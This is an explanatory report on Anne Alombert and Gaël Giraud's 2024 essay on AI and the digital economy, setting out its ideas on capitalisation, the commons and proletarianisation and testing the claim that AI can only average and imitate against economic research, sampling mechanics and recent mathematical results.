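# "Le capital que je ne suis pas !" by Anne Alombert and Gaël Giraud: their critique of AI and the digital economy

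## The book, its authors and the ideas it starts from

*Le capital que je ne suis pas !*, by Anne Alombert and Gaël Giraud, is a French essay on artificial intelligence and the digital economy. Fayard published it on 6 March 2024, about fifteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 198-page book is subtitled *Mettre l'économie et le numérique au service de l'avenir* ("putting the economy and digital technology at the service of the future"). Alombert is a philosopher of technology, and Giraud is an economist and a Jesuit.

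Alombert and Giraud argue that there is nothing intelligent about AI, which collects what human beings already know and can only produce averages and imitations of it. In their account, companies collect this knowledge for profit and turn daily life into a source of income. They see this as the continuation of an older process, which they call capitalisation. This process has already brought shared natural resources under the logic of capital, and it is now doing the same to human knowledge by gathering it into stocks of data and converting it into standardised automatic routines. They propose instead a return to the commons (resources that a community looks after under its own rules) and an economy of contribution, which would pay people for building and sharing knowledge.

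Alombert and Giraud write that the resulting algorithms threaten the existence of the human being, and they warn of a "disappearance of the body" and an "automation of minds". They deny that the reasoning behind AI development is scientifically objective or politically neutral. They then offer what they call an invitation to resist and to invent new ways of living.

The title literally means "the capital that I am not!". The journal portal Cairn.info, on its page *Adrien Tallent*, translates it more naturally as "I am not a form of capital!". The phrase in Alombert and Giraud's own summary that comes closest to explaining the title is "capitalisation des êtres", the capitalisation of beings. On that reading, the "I" would be a person who refuses to be counted as someone else's asset.

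### A philosopher and an economist

Alombert teaches contemporary French philosophy at Université Paris 8. According to her university profile, her doctoral thesis compared how two philosophers of the 1960s, Jacques Derrida and Gilbert Simondon, wrote about humans and technology. Derrida founded deconstruction, a way of reading that looks for places where a text's own oppositions break down. Simondon studied machines as objects with their own history and mode of existence. He criticized what he called the "mythical representation of the robot", the habit of picturing a machine as a human double with a soul and a separate life. Alombert reworked the thesis material in *Penser l'humain et la technique* (2023). That year she also published *Schizophrénie numérique*, a short book for a wider public on the "crisis of the mind" in the age of new technologies.

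The third philosopher behind her work is Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020). From 2016 to 2020 she helped design a research programme he led in Plaine Commune, a group of towns just north of Paris. Stiegler spent his career studying what tools and recording media do to the minds that depend on them, and most of the book's vocabulary comes from him.

Université Paris 8 also lists her as a member, from 2021 to 2025, of the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the French government on digital matters, and as a member of the scientific and foresight committee of the CNIL, the French data protection authority. She was one of five members who led the Conseil's first dossier of that term, on how people build knowledge in the digital age. The Conseil's resulting volume, *Pour un numérique au service des savoirs* (2022), has a chapter on whether algorithms are replacing institutions in sorting and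 legitimating knowledge, and another on new ways of building and sharing knowledge together. The 2024 essay takes up both subjects in much harsher terms.

Giraud came to the subject from economics and ecology. He is a research director at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and was chief economist of the Agence française de développement, the state's development bank, until 2019. He then founded the environmental justice programme at Georgetown University in Washington. His *Composer un monde en commun* (2022), whose title already refers to the commons, is a work of political theology about the ecological crisis.

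Fayard presents the essay as an "analyse croisée", a crossed analysis, by an "unexpected tandem", and assigns no chapter to either author. The thesis still reflects both of their fields. The claim that capital first took over shared natural resources is typical of an environmental economist, and Alombert was already arguing on her own before 2024 that capital now takes over knowledge and expression. Economics adds to her philosophy a mechanism that includes owners and revenues, and her philosophy gives Giraud a reason to think that more is at stake than who gets paid. Dividing the pages between them on this basis would be a guess. They have continued to speak jointly, including in Alombert, Giraud and Pontoizeau's *Entretien avec Anne Alombert et Gaël Giraud* (2026), an interview for an issue on AI of the *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique*.

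### After *Bifurquer*

The essay's direct predecessor is *Bifurquer. Il n'y a pas d'alternative*, which Stiegler published in June 2020, two months before his death, with a group called the Internation Collective. Bishop (2023), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*, describes its members as scientists, mathematicians, philosophers, artists, business leaders, designers, activists and doctors who responded to the climate crisis with a macroeconomic model meant to combat entropy. In physics, entropy is a measure of disorder, but the collective also used the word for the deterioration of living systems and cultures.

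Alombert co-wrote a chapter of the collective's book with the Durham philosopher Gerald Moore and three others, on "planetary detoxification" and the neurobiology of ecological collapse. Durham University's page *Professor Gerald Moore* lists the chapter. She also compiled a lexicon with Michał Krzykawski for the English edition, Stiegler's *Bifurcate* (2021), so she had already defined the collective's terms before she used them with Giraud.

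"To bifurcate" here means to leave a path that leads to exhaustion and take another. Open Humanities Press, which published the English edition, says in its announcement that the new path includes an economy of contribution, based on an income no longer tied to employment, and a revaluation of work as an activity of knowledge. *Bifurquer* came out before any chatbot was widely used, and its first concern was the climate. Four years later, in 2024, Alombert and Giraud end their essay with nearly the same programme, this time as an answer to generative AI.

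Alombert has since set out the reasoning at greater length in two texts, which the rest of this report uses to fill in what the 2024 summary states without argument. The first, *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, is an essay of 11 February 2025 in the online review *La Vie des idées*. It cites the book for the claim that ChatGPT rests on the capitalisation of collective culture. The second, *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, is a published conversation of 2 June 2026 with Henri Verdier and the entrepreneur and essayist Philippe Lemoine. Giraud took part in neither text, so any claim she makes only there is hers alone.

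### Writing as remedy and poison

The oldest idea in the argument comes from Plato. Near the end of the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells an Egyptian story in which the god Theuth has invented writing, along with calculation, geometry and astronomy. Theuth presents writing to King Thamous as a remedy for memory. He has a good case, which Alombert spells out: living memory is inexact, tends to leave out disturbing things and dies with its owner, whereas a written text holds more, is precise and lasts longer than any person. Thamous, who is not promoting the invention and has a people to govern, answers that citizens who can rely on written marks will stop exercising their own memory and will repeat by heart things they have never understood.

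Plato calls the writing that Theuth offers a *pharmakon*, a Greek word that means both remedy and poison. Derrida based a 1968 essay on this double meaning, and Stiegler then extended the idea from writing to every technique. For example, a phone's contact list stores hundreds of numbers without error, and because the list does this, many phone owners can no longer recite their closest friend's number. Alombert therefore rejects talk of technology that simply "augments" people, arguing that each augmentation also diminishes them in some way.

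She draws three dangers of writing from the dialogue: people lose the capacity to remember, culture stops evolving because people repeat things without reinterpreting them, and the sophists, paid teachers of rhetoric who recite speeches on either side of any question, gain power over their listeners. She finds the same dangers in generative AI. She argues that the loss now goes beyond memory, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a text also hands over the act of expression, which draws on their experience and on the reader they imagine.

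Alombert's parallel is suggestive, but part of it is her own. Plato's Thamous complains that writing will make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being so. Alombert takes the sophists from elsewhere in the dialogue, and Plato does not infer that culture would become sterile. The historical record also only partly supports the pessimistic half of the parallel. Thamous was right that memory would weaken, and few people today could recite an epic, but writing also made possible the long accumulation of science and philosophy, including Plato's own. Alombert grants this and calls writing indispensable. The story therefore cannot settle whether AI does more harm than good, but it is useful for showing that the question has two sides.

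In a 2026 conversation, Lemoine asked Alombert why she presented AI as a poison from the outset if everything depends on the dose. She replied that algorithmic technology as such is "pharmacological", meaning that it can be a remedy or a poison, but that it becomes a poison when private companies appropriate it and pursue profit at the public's expense, which she thinks is happening now. She also admitted that she had stressed the poison to counter sales talk that presents chatbots as a cure for loneliness and a replacement for missing teachers.

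Much of the argument depends on this answer, which is not entirely consistent. If ownership is the problem, a publicly owned chatbot trained in the same way should be largely harmless. But Alombert also objects to how language models work. They compute probable sequences of signs, which in her view filters out whatever is unusual, and a change of owner would not alter that. Her 2025 essay partly resolves the inconsistency by calling for changes in what the systems do as well as in political choices and business models. A sceptical reader should still press her hardest on how much of the harm comes from the technique and how much from the firm.

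### When the machine holds the skill

Stiegler called the loss that Thamous feared proletarianisation. He took the word from Marx, who described how the factory reduced the craftsman to an appendage of the machine, but Stiegler changed its meaning. For him, a proletarian is anyone, rich or poor, who has lost a skill or a piece of knowledge because a machine or a written procedure now holds it. In a supermarket bakery, for example, an employee might slide frozen dough into a programmed oven, and possibly nobody in the building knows how to make bread. Stiegler thought the same thing had happened first to workers' know-how, then to consumers' everyday arts of living, and finally to theoretical knowledge. He read the *Phaedrus* as the first description of proletarianisation.

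Alombert has applied the idea to social life, saying in the conversation with Verdier and Lemoine that chatbots risk "proletarianising" people socially. Other people do not always agree or want to listen, so dealing with them takes patience, empathy and tact. These are forms of knowledge that people maintain through practice, which they do not get from a companion that is always available and requires nothing of its user.

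Alombert cites an MIT study on ChatGPT and "cognitive debt" as evidence that delegation weakens skills, and concludes that people who keep delegating their expression can no longer do without the tool. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and many in it could not quote from the essay they had just handed in. Only 18 participants returned for the last session, in which the researchers switched who had ChatGPT. The results are consistent with her worry about effort and memory during a task, but it would take a larger and longer study to show a lasting loss of ability.

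Following Stiegler, Alombert holds that human memory is "organological", meaning that it depends on both the brain and the artificial organs around it, from notebooks to screens. She says intelligence has always been artificial, "from knapped flints to ChatGPT", so her concept of proletarianisation does not presuppose a natural human mind that technology then spoils. The blunt opening claim of the 2024 book should be read with this in mind. Alombert thinks asking whether an algorithmic system is clever or stupid is as meaningless as asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She is concerned with what the system does to the people who use it, and who decides that. A reader can accept all of this and still think that present AI systems are extremely capable.

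### Resources held in common

Finally, the argument relies on the idea of the commons, a resource that a community shares and looks after under rules it sets itself. Many economists long doubted that such an arrangement could last. In a well-known 1968 article, the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where each herder gains by adding another animal but the herders together ruin the grass. Private property and state control seemed to be the only ways to prevent this.

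The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities actually managed shared resources. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. Under a rule of 1517, no villager could send more cows up to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Hay in a barn is easy to check, and the local official who fined offenders had a strong reason to do so because he kept half of the money. The pasture survived for centuries. From many such cases, among them fisheries and irrigation canals, Ostrom identified features that the durable commons shared, including clear membership, a say for users in the rules, monitoring, and penalties that began small. She shared the Nobel prize in economics for this work in 2009. She also documented commons that failed, and she concluded that communities can govern a shared resource given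 the right institutions, without claiming that they generally will.

Alombert and Giraud see this as an alternative to both the company and the state. Alombert cites Wikipedia, whose contributors write and check articles under shared rules, as a digital commons that already works. Reading an encyclopedia article leaves just as much for the next reader, so it cannot be overused as Hardin's pasture can. But a commons of knowledge can still fail if an owner restricts access to it, or if the people who maintain it stop because someone else collects the proceeds.

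## How knowledge and daily life become capital

Alombert and Giraud describe capitalisation as moving from shared natural resources to human knowledge, and from stocks of data to automatic procedures. Finally, companies sell the use of these procedures, often to the same people whose knowledge and habits went into them.

The textbook example of the first step is enclosure in England. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which turned about 6.8 million acres over which villagers held rights into private property. The land was the same, but its owners could now keep villagers' animals off it, so a family that had grazed a cow on the common had to rent pasture or sell the cow.

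The book also gives data centres as a more recent example of pressure on natural resources. They consume large amounts of electricity and cooling water, sometimes in regions prone to drought, as with Meta in Spain and Google in Uruguay (cited in Alombert, 2025, *Pharmacologie de l’ « intelligence artificielle »*). The two stages of the argument therefore overlap, since the industry that collects human knowledge also draws on shared water.

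### From attention to attachment

A social media app first records users' behaviour: what they watch, like and skip, and even where they stop scrolling. Alombert cites a 2022 test of TikTok by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers opened accounts posing as 13-year-old girls. They paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them, and within about three minutes the app was recommending videos related to suicide.

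A recommendation algorithm compares each user's record with those of millions of others and predicts which video will keep that user watching. Infinite scrolling, which the American designer Aza Raskin invented, also keeps people watching, because they no longer have to click for more. Windows asking for consent to data collection often show the "accept" button in a brighter colour than the "refuse" button. Advertisers then pay to reach the people who stay on the screen.

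Alombert describes the product as "brain time", a phrase that French readers associate with Patrick Le Lay. In 2004, as head of the television channel TF1, he said that he sold Coca-Cola available human brain time. Selling attention is thus older than the internet, but platforms do more than sell an audience in bulk, as television channels did. They sell a prediction about each viewer and improve it with every evening the viewer spends there.

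In a 2026 conversation with colleagues, Alombert argues that with chatbots, the attention economy of social networks is continuing as an economy of attachment. Social networks and chatbots both calculate what is probable from large amounts of past data, and both serve companies that want to keep their users. Social networks keep them by showing the next video, while chatbots offer something that resembles a relationship. A chatbot is available at any hour, tends to confirm the user's opinions, and uses the word "I", which she thinks is enough to make people treat it as a person. Replika, a San Francisco company that sells virtual companions, claims ten million customers.

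The claim is worth taking seriously on economic grounds. A platform has to win people's attention again every day, but someone who has confided in one chatbot for a year has a reason to keep using it, and the company holds the record of what they confided.

Attachment describes companion apps well and is a plausible future for free chatbots, but it poorly fits the business market, which makes up much of the present trade. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 9 million paying business users of ChatGPT and 1.6 million weekly users of Codex, the company's programming tool. These customers pay to get work done, and many would leave for a better tool. On a flat subscription, a long conversation also uses computing power without earning the company anything extra. The incentive to keep people talking is stronger where advertisers pay, and OpenAI began testing advertisements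 in ChatGPT in early 2026.

Advertising is also limited evidence for the larger thesis. Verdier pointed out in the same conversation that advertising amounts to only about 1% of world GDP, so if daily life as a whole is becoming a source of profit, most of that profit must come from elsewhere.

### Public text, private model

A chatbot is built from what people have written. Suppose a heating engineer explains on a public forum how to bleed a particular boiler. A company's software copies the page along with billions of others, including newspaper articles, digitised books and Wikipedia. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts the next token well. Further training turns the model into an assistant. The company then charges for access, by subscription or by the amount of text processed. The engineer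 may pay every month for a service that the forum post helped in a tiny way to build, and the company can keep the engineer's questions as a new record.

Alombert uses Marx's vocabulary to describe this. She says that today's generative AI is meant to replace human interpretation and "living labour" with automated calculation and "fixed capital", Marx's term for the machinery that stays in the factory while materials pass through it. In notebooks of 1857–58, Marx described how a society's accumulated knowledge is built into its machines and then belongs to someone other than the workers who use them. On this reading, the AI model is the machine, and the company built it from collective culture. If the engineer does lose skill, that would be a case of proletarianisation.

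To show how much such a machine is worth, Alombert wrote in her 2025 essay that a year after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was valued at more than $80 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gave a valuation more than fifteen times the one Alombert cited.

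The increase fits her argument, because a company that pays few of the people who wrote its training material has become one of the most valuable in the world. But it also counts against a simple version of that argument, since most of the books, articles and forum posts already existed when OpenAI was worth $80 billion. Public text is necessary, but the rise since then must owe more to computing power, better methods, paying customers and hopes of future profit.

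### What capital means here

Alombert and Giraud use "capitalisation" in their summary without defining capital, and the word has several senses. In finance, capitalising an income means expressing future payments as a single sum today. If investors want a return of 5% a year and profits stay constant, an asset is worth its yearly profit divided by 0.05. At that rate, a valuation of $1.25 trillion corresponds to a profit of $62.5 billion every year, forever. The valuation reflects what investors expect OpenAI to earn, and is little guide to what it has taken from anyone.

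Giraud has used the word "capital" more narrowly in his own research. In *Coping with Collapse* (2018), a model of climate change and debt that he published with Emmanuel Bovari and Florent McIsaac, capital is the stock of productive equipment. Investment adds to it, wear reduces it, and climate damage destroys part of it. This definition excludes rivers and languages. In the essay with Alombert, the term covers anything that an owner has turned into a source of private return, including a person's habits. Apart from the essay's starting point in natural resources, Giraud's influence is easiest to see in the question of who maintains a stock while others draw on it, which ecological economists ask about any stock.

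The wide definition leaves open whether the companies profit from people's work or collect a rent. In *Le(s) capitalisme(s) sur fond de révolution technique à base d’IA*, Harribey reviews a 2025 book by the economist Dominique Plihon, who calls the big platforms rentiers that capture value by controlling the cloud and AI. Harribey asks what then remains of the classical Marxist account, in which profit comes from labour. The same question applies to Alombert and Giraud, because "capitalisation" covers both cases. The answer affects policy, since users have a claim to wages if posting and scrolling are unpaid work, but if the companies are collecting rent on something they control, the remedy is to end that control.

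### Words and clouds

Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at the EPFL in Lausanne, defines linguistic capital more exactly, as the sum of the language data that a company has accumulated. He introduced the term "linguistic capitalism" in 2011 for Google's business of auctioning words to advertisers, and has returned to it in *Dealers de mots*, a short book on generative AI that Guillaud (2026) reviews in *Dans le capitalisme des mots*. The value of a company's linguistic capital now depends on the total length of the token sequences to which it has exclusive access, because text that every competitor can copy gives none of them an advantage.

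Kaplan also thinks that Google runs an economy of expression, rather than the economy of attention usually attributed to it. In his view, it profits by acting as an intermediary between people and their writing. When its software completes or corrects a phrase, it steers the writer towards words that have a market value. He adds that Google has digitised more than 40 million books, which he equates with 820 million years of work (about twenty years a book).

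Alombert and Giraud count rivers, gestures and leisure time at home as capital, whereas Kaplan counts only language. His account explains less but is easier to test, because one can check how much text a company holds and who else has it.

*Les géants du numérique sont des prédateurs de la connaissance* (Noyon, 2026) is an interview with Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London who wrote *The Rulers*. Asked what is new about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own the infrastructure, she calls them intellectual monopolies, companies that turn academic research, shared stories and other firms' data into profitable capital. They leave much of the inventing to start-ups in which they invest, public universities and ordinary users, and pirated libraries have been used to train models.

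Rikap's account is close to the book's up to this point, but she locates power in the cloud, the rented computing on which most companies and many governments now run. Its owners can observe the economic activity that passes through it and threaten to cut customers off. She thinks OpenAI and Anthropic hold a much narrower position, since they make advanced models and a cheaper rival could hurt them. OpenAI's February 2026 announcement partly supports her view, because $50 billion of the $110 billion came from Amazon, together with a strategic partnership. The later valuation suggests that investors consider the position less narrow than she does.

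This difference affects which remedies would work. A cooperative that trained a model on freely given text, under rules set by its members, would address most of Alombert and Giraud's complaint. But it might still rent its computers from Amazon, in which case Rikap's main objection would still apply.

### What copying does not take away

Economists have a strong objection to the comparison with enclosure. Data are non-rival, which means any number of people can use them at once without using them up. After a company copies the boiler instructions, the engineer still knows the method, and the forum's readers can still find it.

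Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti worked out the consequences in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). In a simplified form of their model, a firm's output is

Y = D^η × L,

where D is the data it uses, L is its labour, and η measures how much data matter. Take ten firms with one unit of data each. If they keep their data to themselves, D is 1 for every firm. If they share, D is 10 for all of them at the same time. With η at 0.06, every firm's output rises by about 15% with the same workers. No pasture behaves like this, and it means that keeping data locked up is a waste.

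Users also gain a good deal that they do not pay for. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to people and what they pay for it. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked American adults how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which, multiplied by about 82 million users and twelve months, gives roughly $97 billion for 2024, when most users paid nothing. On this view, "dispossession" is an odd word for what happened, since people contributed scraps of text with no extra effort and received help with learning, translation and programming.

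The companies that own AI cannot easily keep the gains to themselves either, because their models can also be copied. Lemoine pointed out in the 2026 conversation that many American firms already use small models trained to imitate large ones, a method called distillation, and that the large models are often open Chinese ones.

### Control, income and upkeep

Copying a text does not use it up, because data are non-rival. Alombert comes close to claiming otherwise when she says that AI companies will soon exhaust cultural resources, much as making electronic devices exhausts rare metals. It would be better to reply to the objection by accepting that data are non-rival and looking for a loss other than depletion.

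One loss is control over data. Jones and Tonetti themselves conclude that firms that own data will hoard them, for fear that a competitor will use the data to replace them. This supports Alombert and Giraud's diagnosis, but Jones and Tonetti's remedy is nearly the opposite of theirs. In the model, people do best when they own their data and sell them to many firms. Each person would then be a small capitalist whose capital is the self, a role the book's title rejects.

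The companies are also inconsistent about copying. Verdier recalled that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had accused the Chinese AI industry of stealing American property. Verdier called this a thief robbing a thief, because the American models came mainly from copying the whole web regardless of licences.

Consumer surplus measures what one person would lose by leaving a platform while everyone else stays, so it does not settle the question of control either. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the American students they studied wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. A survey that asked only about leaving alone would count TikTok as a large benefit to people who wished it did not exist. Whether chatbots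 are a trap of this kind is unknown, but their users depend less on what their friends use.

Then there is income. Alombert objects to the word "learning" for what AI systems do with data, because it draws attention away from paying the people who produced them. One group has been able to insist. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The list of works in the settlement has 482,460 titles, so

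$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,109 per title,

before lawyers' fees. For most trade books, author and publisher split the money equally by default.

The $3,109 per book is about four times the $750 minimum that American law normally sets for statutory damages, so it probably reflects the risk of a trial more than any book's contribution to Claude. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a company that bought a second-hand copy for a few dollars, scanned it and trained on it would have owed nothing more.

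Anthropic had downloaded over seven million pirated copies. The settlement's list is much shorter because it leaves out duplicates and books whose American copyright wasn't registered in time. It also doesn't cover the heating engineer. But the settlement shows that an AI company can pay hundreds of thousands of rights holders when each work has a known owner and a court will enforce the claim. Knowledge that many people built together rarely has a known owner or a claim that a court will enforce.

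The most important part of the reply is about maintaining the sources of data, because this affects future knowledge. *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) describes how generative AI's sudden demand for open data is straining archives of vanished web pages, open software collections and free scientific repositories that librarians, volunteers and researchers have built over thirty years. Even if the data are non-rival, supplying them takes up server capacity and volunteers' time, which are limited.

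There is some evidence that contributions can also fall. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity had fallen by about 25% relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The programmers who stayed away probably got faster answers, but their exchanges were now recorded only by the chatbot company instead of on a page anyone could read. This is close to what Kaplan means by exclusive capital, and it is the best evidence for Alombert and Giraud's thesis, although it comes from a single site in a trade that adopted chatbots early.

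Kaplan also expects an effect on science. If language data become a strategic resource, researchers and governments may come to think it irresponsible to give them away and close collections that are now open. Readers would then lose access to these texts, even though copying does not use them up.

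## Whether AI can only average and imitate

Alombert and Giraud write that AI "n'a rien d'intelligent" (has nothing intelligent about it) and can produce only "moyennisation" (averaging) and "mimétisme" (mimicry). Averaging means that a system trained on past human work can return only what is typical of that work.

Alombert argues in her 2025 essay that language models threaten the renewal of culture because they filter out the improbable. A model calculates which sequence of signs is most probable, given the texts in its training data. Unusual expressions appear there too seldom to affect the calculation, so they vanish from the output. But every new style or theory starts as something unusual, and other people sometimes need decades to understand it. The threat grows as machine-written text spreads online and companies use it to train the next models, which then calculate probabilities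 from text that was already probable.

In the conversation that Alombert and colleagues published in 2026, Lemoine asked how predicting a word differs from predicting a thunderstorm. Alombert replied that a phone that completes a message changes what its owner writes, whereas a forecast does not cause the storm. She said she could predict that 99 people in 100 will get up and go to work, but not that one man will stay at home because he had a nightmare or can no longer stand his boss. She expects fewer such exceptions if people keep accepting what is probable for everyone.

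### Intelligent, stupid or neither

The book's wording is hard to reconcile with Alombert's 2026 view that asking whether an algorithm is intelligent is as meaningless as asking whether a chair is sitting. If the question is meaningless, so is the answer "no". The wording could still mean that the word "intelligent" does not apply to machines, but then averaging and mimicry are no longer reasons for it, because doing something badly does not show that the word for it cannot apply. Averaging makes more sense as a separate claim about what the systems produce, which researchers can test.

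Alombert herself has moved toward this view. She explained in the same conversation that she titled her 2025 book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("on artificial stupidity") because AI systems weaken some human mental capacities and bury good work under masses of insipid text and images, not because the systems are stupid.

French books for general readers often flatly deny that machines are intelligent. A reviewer in La Vie des idées (2026) describes a philosophical introduction to language models whose author criticises hasty claims in the media, mainly those of the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven and the engineer Luc Julia. Julia's 2019 book is titled *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("artificial intelligence does not exist").

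Alombert discusses mimicry by going back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game in which a computer tries to pass for a person in writing. Alombert points out that the computer takes the place of a man who is pretending to be a woman, so it imitates an imitation. She reads Turing as predicting machines that can deceive.

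She adds Simondon's argument that a calculator and a person reach the same sum by different operations, so identical results do not prove identical processes. This is right, but it also weakens the claim that AI can only average. If process and result are separate questions, knowing that a model works by predicting words does not settle how new its results can be.

### How a model picks a word

Suppose a sentence begins "The old house was full of", and the model assigns probabilities to only three possible next words, with 0.6 for "dust", 0.3 for "memories" and 0.1 for "bees". (A real model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens.) The software picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sentence and calculates new probabilities for the word after it.

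A setting called temperature changes the odds before the draw. If p is a word's original probability and T is the temperature, its new probability is

q = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the words).

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2. The squares of the three probabilities are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. In a thousand completions, "bees" would appear about 22 times instead of 100.

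Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. If the total is 0.9, "dust" and "memories" are enough to reach it, so "bees" drops out.

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dust | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| memories | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| bees | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

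Alombert's statement that rare expressions disappear is therefore true under some settings. Other settings only make them rarer, and a high temperature makes them more common. In all these cases, the model picks one word, such as "dust" or "bees", and does not average them, because they have no average.

Which words are probable also depends on the request. If the sentence began "The beekeeper's old house was full of", "bees" might well be the most likely next word. Even a run of likely words soon produces something nobody has written before. If a model picks 100 words in a row, each with a probability of 0.6, the chance of that exact passage is 0.6^100, or less than one in 10^22. New wording is therefore easy to produce, but it doesn't make a text worth reading. It is harder to say whether a model can produce something both new and valuable.

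### Training on answers that a program can check

Predicting human text is only the first stage of training. Developers now add reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result. If three of a model's 100 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those three attempts more probable.

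*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave an early public demonstration of this training, which alone raised a model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The method compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem, and makes the model more likely to repeat what the better ones did. This moves the model away from its own average and towards whatever worked, even if no human ever wrote it down.

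Researchers dispute how much reinforcement learning adds. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem, and the models without this extra training solved at least as many problems as those with it. They concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to find answers it could already find. This doesn't support the claim that AI can only average, because a machine that only averaged would lose an answer that turns up once in several hundred attempts.

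### A conjecture from 1946

The clearest evidence that AI can do more than average comes from geometry. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each inner point has four partners at that distance. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point well inside the grid then has 12 partners.

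Larger grids with well-chosen spacings do better still. Erdős showed that the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant. This rate is only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could beat it.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026). The model could not have copied the answer, because nobody had found it in 80 years. Averaging the opinions in its training data would have produced the opposite answer, since most specialists had expected the conjecture to hold.

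Alombert could reply that the model recombined existing mathematics, and that humans posed the problem and checked the solution. Both points are true, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and she says that every real invention comes from an original interpretation of the past. In the conversation published the month after the disproof, she named a new mathematical theorem as an example of the singular events that renew a culture. By that standard, an AI system has produced such an event, so the strong claim that AI can only average and imitate is false.

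The disproof does not refute the weaker claim that widespread use of AI makes cultural output as a whole more uniform. A model that can settle an old conjecture might still give a million people nearly the same wedding speech. A program can check a proof but not whether a speech is original, so developers rely largely on human ratings to train models for such tasks. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research suggesting that this kind of training may itself reduce diversity.

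### Time is a river

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of how similar AI answers are, in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times. Software then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1, and unrelated answers score close to 0.

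When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

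In their most striking example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these results need a fairer comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, and these naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Some of it remains unexplained, because the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

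They also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models, which gave 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and other metaphors included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Of the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so these figures overstate the general lack of variety.

As in the example of the dust and the bees, rare choices survive but are few. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, so the rarer ideas are available to anyone who asks for them. Many people will take the first answer, though, and Jiang and colleagues argue that users should not have to adjust their prompts to get variety. People described time as a river long before computers, but neither team collected metaphors from people. Without a human baseline,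 nobody can say how much narrower the models are than human writers.

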